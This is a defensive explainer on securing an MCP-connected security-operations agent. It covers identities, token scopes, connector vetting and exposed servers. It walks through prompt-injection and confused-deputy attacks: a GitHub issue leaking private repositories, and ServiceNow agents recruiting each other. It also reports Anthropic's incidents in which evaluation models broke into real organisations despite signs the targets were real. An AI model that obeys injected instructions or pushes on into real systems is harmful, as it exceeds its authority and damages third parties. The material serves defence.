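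New message headers state each web request's method and tool name outside the main body, so that a gateway can route or block the request without reading the rest. An attacker could write "search_logs" in the header and "delete_logs" in the body. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri warn in *The New MCP Specification* that a gateway might approve the first while the server runs the second. Servers must reject a request whose header and body don't match, so the attack works only if the server skips this check. The installer can test for that by sending a mismatched request.

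A gateway that reads only the tool's name also cannot tell which machine a request would isolate. The revision lets a server copy chosen arguments, such as a device ID, into headers, but they are then visible to every proxy and in every log along the route. That exposure may be acceptable for a device ID but probably not for a search containing an employee's name.

Zavodchik and colleagues also warn about the extra information that a client can attach to each request. This information is unsigned, so an attacker could add a claim to be an administrator. The client's name travels in the same field, so an EDR log that records only this name shows who the caller claimed to be. The log should record the identity from the verified token.

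Optional extensions create two other exposures. MCP Apps lets a server display interactive panels inside the host. An attacker could plant code in a log entry, which a poorly written server might then turn into a false login form. The host has to confine such panels to a sandbox, but an analyst can still type a password into the form. The Tasks extension lets a server run long jobs in the background, so an attacker could start many resource-intensive searches and disconnect. The six-tool company needs no interactive panels, so it can leave MCP Apps off. If it needs Tasks for slow searches, it should cap how many can run at once.

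Pik's argument about files is weaker. In July the maintainers deprecated Roots, a feature through which a client tells a server which folders to use, and Pik describes this as the loss of the protocol's "one structural enforcement point". But Roots could not stop servers from opening other folders. Pik's main example, in which an agent read 340 files while producing a usage report, happened before the deprecation. Roots also keeps working for at least a year. An installer who needs a real limit still has to set it in the operating system.

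Both sides of this debate have commercial interests. Pik works for Backslash, which sells software for employees' computers, and argues that network gateways cannot detect the new risks. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri work for Akamai, which sells network protection, and recommend blocking attacks before they reach the server. Both are partly right, because a gateway that decrypts traffic can read a handle in a request to a remote server but cannot monitor a local server running on an analyst's laptop. Both articles appeared before the final version of the protocol and base their arguments on its design. Neither reports observed attacks on the new features.

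### One shared review or one shared flaw

Supporters of a common protocol argue that it reduces mistakes. If six connectors use the same library for logins, retries and message formats, one expert review and one update can cover all six, instead of each connector needing its own. The objection is that a flaw in the library is then present in all six at once.

The best-known evidence for the objection concerns local servers. The host starts a local server by running a command from its settings and then exchanges text with it, an arrangement called stdio. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, which the security company OX Security published in April 2026, reports that the official libraries in every supported programming language run whatever command the settings contain. If a web application lets a visitor edit those settings, the visitor can run any command on the machine.

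OX Security's researchers used this to run commands on six live commercial platforms. They made more than 30 disclosures to software makers, and their table of published vulnerabilities lists ten affected products, three of which had been patched. In the coding tool Windsurf, the attack needed only hidden instructions in text that the agent read, with no click from the user. A SOC agent that can write files on its host's machine could be open to the same attack if those files include the MCP settings.

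The company counts more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These numbers need more caution, because downloading the library does not make a system vulnerable unless an attacker also has a way to change the settings. The six platforms and the list of products are much firmer evidence than the estimate of 200,000.

Anthropic declined to change the design. It told OX Security that the behaviour was expected, that stdio's way of starting programs was a secure default, and that developers were responsible for checking what reached the settings. Other makers answered similarly. The makers of FastMCP, a popular framework for building MCP servers, replied that stdio starts a program "by design, per the MCP specification", according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. Anthropic later added a warning to its security notes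 that developers should use stdio adapters with caution. Nothing in the July list of changes alters how stdio starts a program, but the official guidance requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the full command and get the user's approval first.

When so many developers make the same mistake with a library, the library's design is part of the cause, even if the maintainers are right that a feature for starting programs has to start programs. OX Security proposed that the official libraries should run only commands declared in advance or on an approved list, and argued that this change would protect every project built on them. It would help, but less than OX suggests. One of the ten products, Upsonic, already had an approved list, and attackers could get around it with "npx", a permitted program that downloads and runs other programs. Existing installations would also stay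 exposed until somebody updated them.

Whether connectors should share code depends on how likely a serious flaw is and how much harm it does when it affects every connector at once. As an invented example, suppose six separately written connectors each have a 5% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, and the expected number of flawed connectors is 0.3. If a well-reviewed shared library has a 1% chance of such a flaw, the expected number falls to 6 × 0.01 = 0.06, but a flaw would affect all six connectors together. The shared library is still the better choice unless losing all six tools at once does more than 30 times (0.3 ÷ 0.01) the harm of losing one.

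In most offices it would not, but in a SOC it might, because analysts use each tool to check the others. If an attacker controls only the EDR connector, the firewall logs in the SIEM can still show that a laptop reported as isolated is sending data. An attacker who also controls the SIEM connector can hide that traffic. Attackers also have more reason to search for flaws in a library that thousands of companies use than in one company's private code, which raises the 1%.

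Shared review also covers less than its supporters suggest, because a reviewer can check the library once, but every vendor writes its own code for what "search_logs" or "isolate" does. An installer can't assume that somebody has reviewed a server just because it appears in a public catalogue. OX Security submitted a harmless test version of a malicious server to 11 catalogues, and nine accepted it.

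Choosing a different agent protocol would not avoid these problems. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) compares MCP with A2A, Agora and ANP, and identifies twelve protocol-level risks in setting up, running and updating such systems. Its MCP experiment examines how calls reach the wrong server when several are connected. The July version of MCP does not require a central register of tool names. If the company's SIEM and mail gateway both offer a tool called "search", the host should add a prefix to tell them apart, but this too is only a recommendation. An installer can check for the prefixes in a minute by reading the combined tool list that the model receives.

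For the six-tool company, MCP is a reasonable choice for read-only connections. The vendors maintain much of the code, and a fault there would expose data but could not by itself disable an account. The company should prefer remote servers with a login to local ones started through stdio. If it needs a local server, it should keep the settings file where neither the agent nor any web form can change it. State-changing actions can still start with an MCP call, as long as the call goes to the SOAR playbook. The analysts' manual way of isolating a laptop should not use MCP, so that it still works if someone finds a flaw in the shared library.

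## Giving the agent an identity and permissions

The EDR has to check which account sent a request, whether the request arrives through an MCP server, a gateway or a SOAR playbook. Somebody therefore has to decide whose account the agent uses, what that account can do and how long its credentials last. The agent can use an analyst's account, have its own standing account, or receive a short-lived permission for each task.

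| Arrangement | What a thief can do with the credential | How long it works | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's account | Anything the analyst can do, in every tool that accepts the login | Until somebody notices and cancels it | The analyst |
| Agent's standing account | Anything the agent can do, on any case | Until somebody notices and cancels it | The agent |
| Permission for each task | Only what one case needs | Minutes | The agent, plus the case and the person who delegated the task if the tool records them |

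Letting the agent use an analyst's account is the quickest option, because the analyst already has access to all six tools. But if the log shows that the analyst disabled an account at 03:12, an investigator cannot tell whether it was the analyst, the agent, or someone who stole the agent's copy of the credential. An unattended agent also cannot answer a login prompt on the analyst's phone, so an engineer may turn that protection off. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends delegation instead, in which the access token names both the person who gave the authority and the agent that uses it.

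With a standing account, the agent's actions are logged under its own name. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want every agent to have its own identity and keys, and warn that attackers can steal keys that never change or are shared between agents. But a standing account stays active when the agent is idle, and its permissions have to cover every case the agent might meet.

Giving the agent a separate, short-lived credential for each task greatly limits what a thief can do with a stolen one. The company then needs a service to issue these credentials, and anyone who can impersonate the agent to that service can request more. Short lifetimes do not stop an attacker who misleads the agent, because the agent then uses a valid credential.

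### The Drift token theft

In August 2025, attackers used the standing credentials of Drift, Salesloft's AI chat product, to copy data from many companies at once. Drift puts a chat agent on its customers' websites. It connected to many customers' Salesforce systems, which hold sales and support records, and stored the OAuth tokens for those connections.

The attackers broke into the vendor, so they did not need to deceive the chat agent. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, investigators found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export Salesforce records, which they searched for passwords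 and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

Several of the companies affected were security companies. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* names Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud and Tanium as well as Cloudflare. Elastic found that its Salesforce data was safe but that one email account had been exposed through Drift's separate email connection.

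According to Cloudflare's timeline (2025), the attacker logged in with the stolen credential on 12 August and spent several days learning how the support system worked. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job. Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare didn't hear about the theft until 23 August. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

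Shorter token lifetimes alone would probably not have prevented this. Three minutes was enough for the export, and the attackers could have replaced expired tokens with the refresh tokens they had stolen. Restricting where the tokens worked would have helped more. Genuine Drift traffic came from a known list of IP addresses, and Clari/Salesloft told customers to treat a successful Drift login from any other address as suspect. If Salesforce had accepted the tokens only from the listed addresses, the attackers could not have used them from their rented servers. Narrower permissions would also have helped, since a tool that lets website visitors contact a company has little need to export every support case.

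OAuth made the cleanup easier because Salesloft could cancel the tokens centrally, while customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke each key themselves. A SOC that buys a hosted agent should ask where the vendor keeps the tokens for the SOC's SIEM and EDR, and who can cancel them at night.

### The ServiceNow impersonation flaw

An attacker does not need a user's credential if the agent accepts a false claim about who is instructing it. ServiceNow sells software for ticketing and other internal services, and its AI agents can act with the rights of the person who instructs them. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security for such software, reported a way to instruct those agents in another person's name. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

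The flaw was in a service that let outside programs pass messages to ServiceNow's chatbot. A program had to present a secret, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. The program also supplied the user's email address, and ServiceNow accepted this as proof of identity. Anyone with the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore message the chatbot as that administrator.

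Costello considered this fairly minor without the AI agents, since an attacker could do little more than send support staff a misleading message. But one agent supplied with the product could create records in any table, including those for users and their roles. In a demonstration, Costello used that agent to create an account and give it administrator rights.

The agent asked for confirmation before each change. Its replies went to a fixed address elsewhere, so Costello could not see the question, but Costello could wait about ten seconds and send a message telling the agent to proceed. The approval step failed because the person making the request could also approve it. In the six-tool company, the second analyst should therefore approve an account closure inside the SOAR software, after a separate login, and never by replying to the ticket.

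ServiceNow fixed its hosted systems on 30 October, a week after the report, by changing the secret and removing the powerful agent. The Hacker News (2026) reported that customers who ran the software themselves had to install an update. The public record listed no known exploitation when a US government agency assessed the flaw in January 2026. Costello also found that an active agent could run this way even if the customer had never deployed it to a chat channel. A SOC should therefore switch off any sample agents that come with a product.

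### From a ticket to a disabled account

An attacker can exploit the confused deputy problem without stealing a credential or forging an identity. Suppose the six-tool company has connected its agent directly to the identity system, and a temporary warehouse worker wants to lock out the payroll manager. The worker can file tickets but cannot change anyone else's account.

1. The worker files a ticket claiming that the payroll manager's account is sending phishing emails and that IT wants it disabled. The ticketing system confirms that the worker may file tickets.
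2. The agent opens the ticket using its own account. The worker's claim is now in the model's input, along with the company's instructions.
3. The agent looks up recent sign-ins and finds one from a new city, because the manager is travelling. The model treats this as supporting evidence.
4. The agent asks the identity system to disable the manager's account, and sends its own credential with the request.
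5. The identity system checks whether the agent may disable accounts. It may, so the manager is locked out.
6. The identity system's log records that the agent disabled the account. The worker's name appears only in the ticketing system.

Each system checked only the account that called it, and the identity system never received the worker's name. The ticket contained no hidden instructions, so a filter for prompt injection would probably have let it through. Moving the action into a SOAR playbook does not solve the problem if the playbook checks only whether the agent may start it, because the playbook then becomes the confused deputy.

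One fix is to limit the agent to actions the requester is permitted to take. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to do so. Checking the employee's own permissions would prevent the deletion.

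In a SOC, the same limit would block legitimate work. Companies want every employee to report hacked accounts, but most employees cannot disable one. An alert from the EDR has no human requester. The company should instead treat a ticket as a lead to investigate and never as permission to act. The playbook can require evidence from a source that the requester cannot write to, and identify the requester to the analyst who approves the action. An analyst who sees that a warehouse worker reported the payroll manager's account as hacked can phone the manager before approving anything.

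The requester's rights do matter when the agent replies. If it posts the manager's sign-in locations on the ticket, the worker sees information that only SOC staff should have.

### Access broader than the task

A deceived agent can do more harm if its permissions cover more than its current task. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this with GitHub, where developers keep code in public and private repositories. Invariant Labs put instructions for an agent in an issue, a report that anyone can file on a public repository. The repository's owner then asked an agent to look at the open issues. The agent followed the instructions in the issue, read the owner's private repositories and published details from them in the public one, including the owner's salary.

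The task needed only one repository, but the agent could access all of them. The NSA describes this as "blanket access" for the tools to act on the user's behalf. The agent used its own valid credential, and the attack did not depend on a bug in GitHub's MCP server. The application asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to allow every call and stop watching. The test used Claude 4 Opus, which is now old, and a newer model might ignore the instructions. Narrower access would limit the damage with any model.

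Invariant Labs recommends letting an agent use only one repository per session. The six-tool company can similarly limit access by case, so that an agent investigating the accountant's laptop can open the accountant's messages but not the chief executive's. If the investigation leads to another mailbox, the agent has to request access to it.

GitHub has since added several protections. In September, GitHub (2025) introduced OAuth login with short-lived credentials, which reduces the harm if credentials are stolen but does not narrow what the agent can reach. In December, GitHub (2025) announced a lockdown mode against untrusted content. Since January, the server has also hidden tools that an older type of token lacks the scopes to use (GitHub, 2026). Hiding tools would not stop the attack if the token can read private repositories, because the tool for reading them stays visible.

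GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) later reported an identity problem in the lockdown mode itself. When several people used one server over the web, the server ran lockdown queries for all of them with the first person's credentials. A SOC that shares one server among analysts should test it with two accounts that have different rights and check that each gets the right answer.

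### Permissions checked only once

A permission that was right when the agent started may be wrong when it acts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that handles customer support tickets. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker later takes over the component. The agent still relies on saved authorisation decisions, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should need a fresh check each time, and then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

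Suppose the connector in the six-tool company checks at 08:00 on Monday whether the agent may disable accounts, and saves the answer. At noon, the SOC manager withdraws the permission after a mistake. If the connector uses its own powerful account and does not check again until it restarts, the agent can keep disabling accounts for weeks. A permission written into a token can also remain usable after it is withdrawn, but only until the token expires, which is at most 30 minutes for a 30-minute token. If the tool also checks for cancelled tokens, it can reject the token sooner.

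The agencies therefore recommend that a central policy service check every request. This would solve the problem in the support-ticket example but not in their procurement example, where an organisation gives an agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. An attacker who takes over a minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because they show a trusted agent doing permitted things. The policy service would allow each request because nobody had reduced the agent's permissions.

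Someone also has to review which permissions the agent still needs. Mitra and colleagues propose continuous audits that remove unused ones. This works well for tools that only read data, but a SOC should be careful with emergency actions, because the agent may have gone three months without isolating a laptop only because there was no outbreak.

### Why OAuth fits long-running agents poorly

OAuth was designed for a person using a browser. The person logs in, sees the access an application requests and approves it, and the application receives a token. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that agents break OAuth's assumptions because they often act long after anyone has logged in and call several services during one task. Engineers who use OAuth unchanged end up replaying a user's token or using a static key with broad permissions.

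A triage agent that receives an alert at 03:00 has no user to ask. The organisation's policy may also have changed since the agent last ran, as *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out. The paper proposes two levels of permission. A person grants a long-lived "standing delegation", which cannot be used on a tool directly but lets the system create a short-lived permission each time the agent runs. For example, the SOC manager might authorise the agent to investigate alerts until the end of March, and a token service would then issue a 30-minute permission for each alert.

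This design moves the long-lived secret to the token service but does not remove it. An attacker who can request permissions in the agent's name is in much the same position as the thieves who held Drift's refresh tokens. The token service should therefore keep its keys away from the agent and check that each request refers to a real, open case.

OAuth's scopes are also too coarse. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope permits a kind of operation rather than the particular operation a task needs. An agent asked to pay $100 should not be able to pay $499 just because its spending limit is $500. Similarly, a scope for isolating machines covers the payroll server even when the task is to isolate only the accountant's laptop. With the Rich Authorization Requests extension, a permission can name a single laptop, but only if the EDR supports the extension. Otherwise the playbook has to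 restrict the agent to that laptop.

OAuth was also not designed to efficiently handle agents delegating to other agents, according to *Overlaying Governance* (2026). *AIP* (2026), which proposes an alternative protocol, objects that only the login service can narrow a token's scope, so an agent cannot give a helper agent a copy with fewer permissions. It also claims that exchanging one token for another leaves no record of who first gave the authority. This claim is too strong, because *AI Identity* describes exchanged tokens with separate fields for the user and the agent, which provide a record if the login service fills them in and the tool logs them.

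Even *AIP* describes OAuth as the better choice when a person connects to a service within one organisation, because it is mature and almost all software supports it. The six-tool company has one agent and one identity system, so it is closer to that case than to a network of agents from different companies. The company can use OAuth and add a token service instead of adopting a new protocol that its vendors don't support.

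### Permissions for the six-tool agent

The joint guidance recommends separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with delegations that expire. In the table below, the agent reads data and proposes actions, which the SOAR software carries out. The times are starting points for this invented company. The university SOC's timings suggest that 30 minutes should cover most investigations.

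| Job | Account | Permitted | Permission expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Agent's reader account | Search the SIEM; view EDR activity, accounts and sign-ins | After 30 minutes, renewable while the case is open |
| Reading | Agent's reader account | Open the messages and tickets that belong to the case | After 30 minutes, renewable while the case is open |
| Reading | Agent's reader account | Look up domains that appear in the alert or logs | After 30 minutes, renewable while the case is open |
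| Deciding | Agent's proposal account | Add labelled notes to the case; send a proposed action to the SOAR | When the case closes, or after eight hours |
| Acting | SOAR | Isolate one laptop, up to five an hour | After one use or five minutes; the isolation itself ends after four hours unless an analyst extends it |
| Acting | SOAR | Quarantine one message | After one use or five minutes |
| Acting | SOAR, after a second analyst approves | Disable one ordinary account | After one use, or five minutes from the approval |
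| Acting | An analyst's own account | Isolate a server, disable an administrator, delete a message permanently or close an alert | At the end of the analyst's login session |
| Changing permissions | Identity team only | Change any entry in this table | At the end of the login session, with a second person's approval |

The five-minute permission to disable an account starts when the second analyst approves the action. If it started when the agent proposed the action, it would usually expire in the approval queue. Expiry also does not cancel a command that the EDR has already accepted, so the playbook has to cancel any isolation still pending when the case closes.

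The agent must have no way to change its own permissions. The six agencies recommend this rule, but it is easy to break by accident because the agent's account is in the same identity system that the agent helps to manage. An agent with general permission to edit users could add its own account to the administrators' group. The playbook should refuse any action on the accounts of the agent, the SOAR or the analysts who supervise them. The agent should not be able to edit the playbooks or the settings files that store these limits. If the agent files a ticket asking for more access, the identity team should see that a machine wrote it.

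Some products cannot enforce the table as written. As described earlier, CrowdStrike Falcon's permission to contain a host also allows a program to hide one, so only the playbook can allow one action without the other. An engineer should mark such entries, because they no longer hold if someone obtains the SOAR's credential.

### Delay and upkeep

Issuing tokens adds little delay. If the agent needs a token for each of six tools, and each takes an assumed fifth of a second to issue, the tokens add 1.2 seconds to an investigation that takes minutes. Waiting for a person's approval takes much longer. If the second analyst is asleep when the agent proposes disabling a stolen account, the thief keeps access to the account until someone responds. The company has to pay someone to be on call or accept that risk.

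The token service also has to keep running. If it fails, the safe response is to refuse new permissions, which stops the agent within half an hour. The analysts' own accounts must not depend on the token service.

Any remaining long-lived credentials need regular replacement. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its third-party connections every week. For six connectors, weekly replacement means 312 changes a year, compared with 24 for quarterly replacement. Software can do most of this, but someone has to fix any connector that still uses the old secret. Short-lived tokens also cause failures, such as when one expires halfway through a slow SIEM search. An engineer who sees this often will be tempted to extend every token's lifetime to a year.

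A small SOC may not be able to run a token service. It could instead give the agent a standing, read-only account in each tool, accept logins to that account only from the agent's server, and reserve single-use permissions for the SOAR's actions. An attacker who took over the server could then read a great deal, including mail, but could not use the agent's credentials to disable anyone's account.

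## Installing and configuring the connectors

Permissions limit the agent only if the connectors enforce them. The engineer who installs a connector has six steps to work through.

| Step | Usual fault | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Check who maintains it | The maintainer has left, or a stranger has used a familiar name | Reports of flaws go unanswered; the product's vendor doesn't link to the project |
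| Review the code and fix the version | The install command fetches the newest release | Two machines run different code under one name |
| Restrict network access | The server answers anyone who can reach it | It lists its tools to a caller with no credential |
| Switch off unneeded functions | The product arrives with them switched on | The agent's tool list contains functions nobody requested |
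| Record the settings | They exist only in an administrator's console | Nobody knows who changed a setting, or when |
| Check again after every update | The update restores a default or alters a tool | The live settings differ from the record |

### Who maintains the connector

Suppose the company's ticketing vendor offers no MCP server, and the engineer finds three in a public catalogue with the product's name in their titles. The catalogue's operator may not have checked any of them. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX Security examined 15,465 listed servers and found no vetting by marketplaces, and that OX had earlier got a test version of a malicious server into nine of 11 catalogues. Some listings pointed to expired domains. Anyone who registered one of those domains could receive requests meant for the old server, including any credentials in them.

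One of the three may also be a malicious imitation that an attacker published under a legitimate or similar name. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this "squatting" and recommend keeping a trusted registry of outside components. The quickest first check is whether the ticketing vendor's own website links to the project.

An abandoned connector is hard to notice because it keeps working. The NSA warns that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) describes reporting 68 vulnerabilities in live servers. Some developers fixed theirs within a day, while others did not reply for weeks or had abandoned the code and left the server running.

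Popularity is a poor substitute for these checks. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry and found almost no correlation between a project's GitHub stars and its number of weaknesses. Popular projects had fewer weaknesses than others of the same size and age, but they also tended to be larger, and larger projects had more weaknesses.

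### Reviewing the code and fixing the version

*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that 3,007 of the 18,770 active servers in the official registry (16.0%) ran remotely and published neither a package nor source code, which leaves the company no code to review. The company should accept such a server only from the vendor whose product it connects. If that product is a hosted SIEM, the vendor already has the company's logs, and using anyone else's server would expose them to another party.

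If the code is available, the engineer should first review the functions that accept a command, a filename or a web address. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 MCP vulnerabilities among 119 published records. Most were command injection, path traversal or remote code execution, in which an attacker runs a program on the server's machine. In command injection, the server passes an argument to the operating system, which runs part of it as a command. Path traversal uses a filename such as "../../passwords" to reach files outside the permitted folder. A SOC agent may copy such an argument from an attacker's email.

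Automated scanners help less than their scores suggest. Chen et al. (2026) found that existing scanners marked 96.89% of servers as risky, and judged these signals unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band (*MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, 2026). Kraishan checked a sample of warnings by hand and found that 39 of 42 warnings about loosely specified software packages were right, but only 7 of 42 about command injection were. Engineers should treat a warning as a prompt to review the server.

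After the review, the engineer records the exact version and cryptographic hash of the connector and of each outside package it uses, and installs them only from copies stored inside the company. Pinning versions keeps out hostile updates but also security fixes, so someone has to follow the projects' announcements and test urgent fixes within a day or so.

### How many servers are open to strangers

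Most MCP servers were designed to run on a user's own machine or a trusted network, and the protocol doesn't require a login. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* shows that a single request to a server reachable from outside can return its name and a full description of its tools. Some servers then carry out calls using stored credentials. If the SIEM connector worked this way, a stranger with no account could search the company's logs.

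Attackers are already looking for MCP servers. The SANS Internet Storm Center published an analysis of 14 days of logs from a small web host that ran no MCP software. Outsiders had systematically probed it for MCP servers and AI configuration files.

Measured rates of exposure vary widely. Padilla and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, 2026) tested live servers, while Kraishan and *My Credentials, Please* (2026) examined code.

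| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | Search engines for internet-connected devices, then an opening MCP message | 40.55% offered tools without a login |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 464 live servers found in one scan | Eleven public sources, then an opening MCP message | 106 (23%) accepted tool calls without a credential |
| Kraishan, August 2026 | Code of 14,353 servers | Pattern matching, with a sample of warnings checked by hand | 9.57% appeared open to unauthenticated access, or 6.83% after correcting for false alarms |
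| *My Credentials, Please*, October 2026 | Code of 4,292 servers | Automated code analysis | 2,818 (66%) flagged for potential vulnerabilities |

The code studies do not estimate how many servers are reachable. A server whose code accepts any connection may still be behind a company firewall, and a flagged server may have no real flaw. The 66% is a share of the servers the program could analyse, not of all 21,097 listings in the catalogue.

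The live tests come closer to measuring exposure, but many of the open servers may be unimportant. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of them and found mostly tests and demonstrations. In Padilla's study, 41.6% of the servers found in one scan had disappeared three days later. Padilla also excluded servers that answered the opening message with a login error, which probably raises the open share. The paper reports that 91.8% of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth, but some of those used API keys or other tokens, so the share without a login was lower.

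The exceptions can still be serious. One open server that Zhou and colleagues found let anyone who connected query an internal customer database of more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers. Requiring a login does not guarantee safety either, as the researchers found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they could test fully. Those 119 may be worse than average, because the researchers had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls.

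### Testing who can connect

The engineer can test a new connector in a few minutes by sending it two requests. One sent from outside the permitted network should get no answer, and one sent from inside without a credential should be refused. If either request returns a list of tools, the connector isn't ready.

A connector can have a working login page and still admit anonymous callers. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that IBM disclosed in October 2026 in Langflow, a program for building agent workflows. Langflow had automatic login switched on by default, and anyone who sent a request to the auto-login address received an administrator's session. Earlier fixes had shortened the life of the session's tokens but still allowed anonymous callers to get one. A company that installed those fixes would have remained exposed, which it could have discovered by sending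 another anonymous request to that address.

Test software needs the same care as the connectors. CVE-2025-49596 was a flaw in MCP Inspector, which developers use to test MCP servers. Versions before 0.14.1 didn't check who sent a request, so a crafted message could run commands on the developer's machine. A malicious web page open in the developer's browser could send that message, even if the machine was not reachable from the internet. The usual sign of this problem is a test program still listening on a laptop weeks after the tests ended. Engineers should run such tools on a machine with no live SOC credentials and remove them afterwards.

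The connector's outgoing traffic should be restricted too. The SIEM connector needs to reach only the SIEM and perhaps the login service, so a filtering proxy can block everything else. An engineer should test the block by trying to reach an outside website from the connector's machine, because the connector will work normally even if the block is missing.

### When a test network was open to the internet

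In 2026, a missing block of this kind let Anthropic's models break into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September. An outside company, Irregular, built the tests, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

The model had internet access during the tests, although every prompt said it had none. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left access open, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July. Anthropic found three incidents in that review and a fourth in August, in records its first search had missed.

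| Model | What it did | When signs suggested the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared the fictional target's name, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data | Its reasoning identified the company as real, but it continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public store of Python software, and used credentials from one of the 15 systems that ran it | It kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
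| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet examined this in depth |

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened without the configuration fault, which kept the test environments from being isolated as intended. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models.

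In September, Anthropic revised that view and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now faults the models for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and for recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

Anthropic's researchers tested this by restarting the models partway through the recorded runs with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most of its reruns.

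The faults were weaker in newer models but still present. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do the same on a real network.

These results come from Anthropic's study of its own models, although the evaluation organisation METR is investigating independently. The models were given attack tasks and ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and a SOC agent that searches logs has a very different task.

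An engineer might write in the agent's instructions that the EDR connector leads to a test system, and a colleague might later switch the connector to the live one. The agent could then isolate laptops that are in use because its instructions describe the work as an exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends verifying that a test environment is isolated before every evaluation. It also advises writing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that the agent has no access may turn out to be false. The SOC should still enforce the limit outside the model.

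### Functions that are on by default

A product can also be unsafe when every part of it works as designed. In November 2025, AppOmni showed this with Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's business software. Three default settings let one agent recruit another:

- The language model supports agent discovery, the feature that finds another agent to help with a task.
- Agents published to the same chat channel join the same team.
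- Each published agent is discoverable by the rest of its team.

Aaron Costello, who also found the ServiceNow impersonation flaw, created a ServiceNow user who could file tickets but not read other people's. This user filed a ticket containing instructions to copy the text of a confidential ticket into it, with another agent's help if necessary. An administrator then asked a harmless agent to categorise the new ticket. That agent could not edit records, so it called on one that could. The second agent ran with the administrator's rights and copied the confidential text into the new ticket, where the user could read it, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on.

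ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Costello agreed the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" and described it as expected under certain default options. An engineer who waited for a patch would therefore have stayed exposed. The administrator had asked only for a category, and the instruction to copy came from someone with fewer rights, although recruiting is the purpose of the feature and the administrator was allowed to read both tickets.

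AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, but its main recommendations need only configuration changes. A customer can put agents with different tasks in separate teams and require approval for any tool that changes records or sends email. The customer should also check that one override setting is still off, because when it is on, every tool of an affected agent runs without approval.

The six-tool company should list the functions it allows for all its connectors and block the rest. If it listed only the functions to block, the agent could immediately use any new function added in an update.

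### Two tools with the same name

Removing unneeded functions also reduces the chance that two tools share a name, like the two "search" tools in the earlier example. If the names have no prefixes to tell them apart, the agent may search the mail instead of the SIEM for a suspicious domain, find nothing, and report that no computer contacted the domain. The report would look normal, but an engineer can catch the mistake by asking the agent to search the SIEM for a made-up domain and then checking which server's log contains the query.

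An attacker can cause a name clash deliberately. The NSA describes programs that automatically looked up tool names in public registries or local files, so attackers could get their own code loaded by giving it a matching name. The SOC should switch off this automatic lookup.

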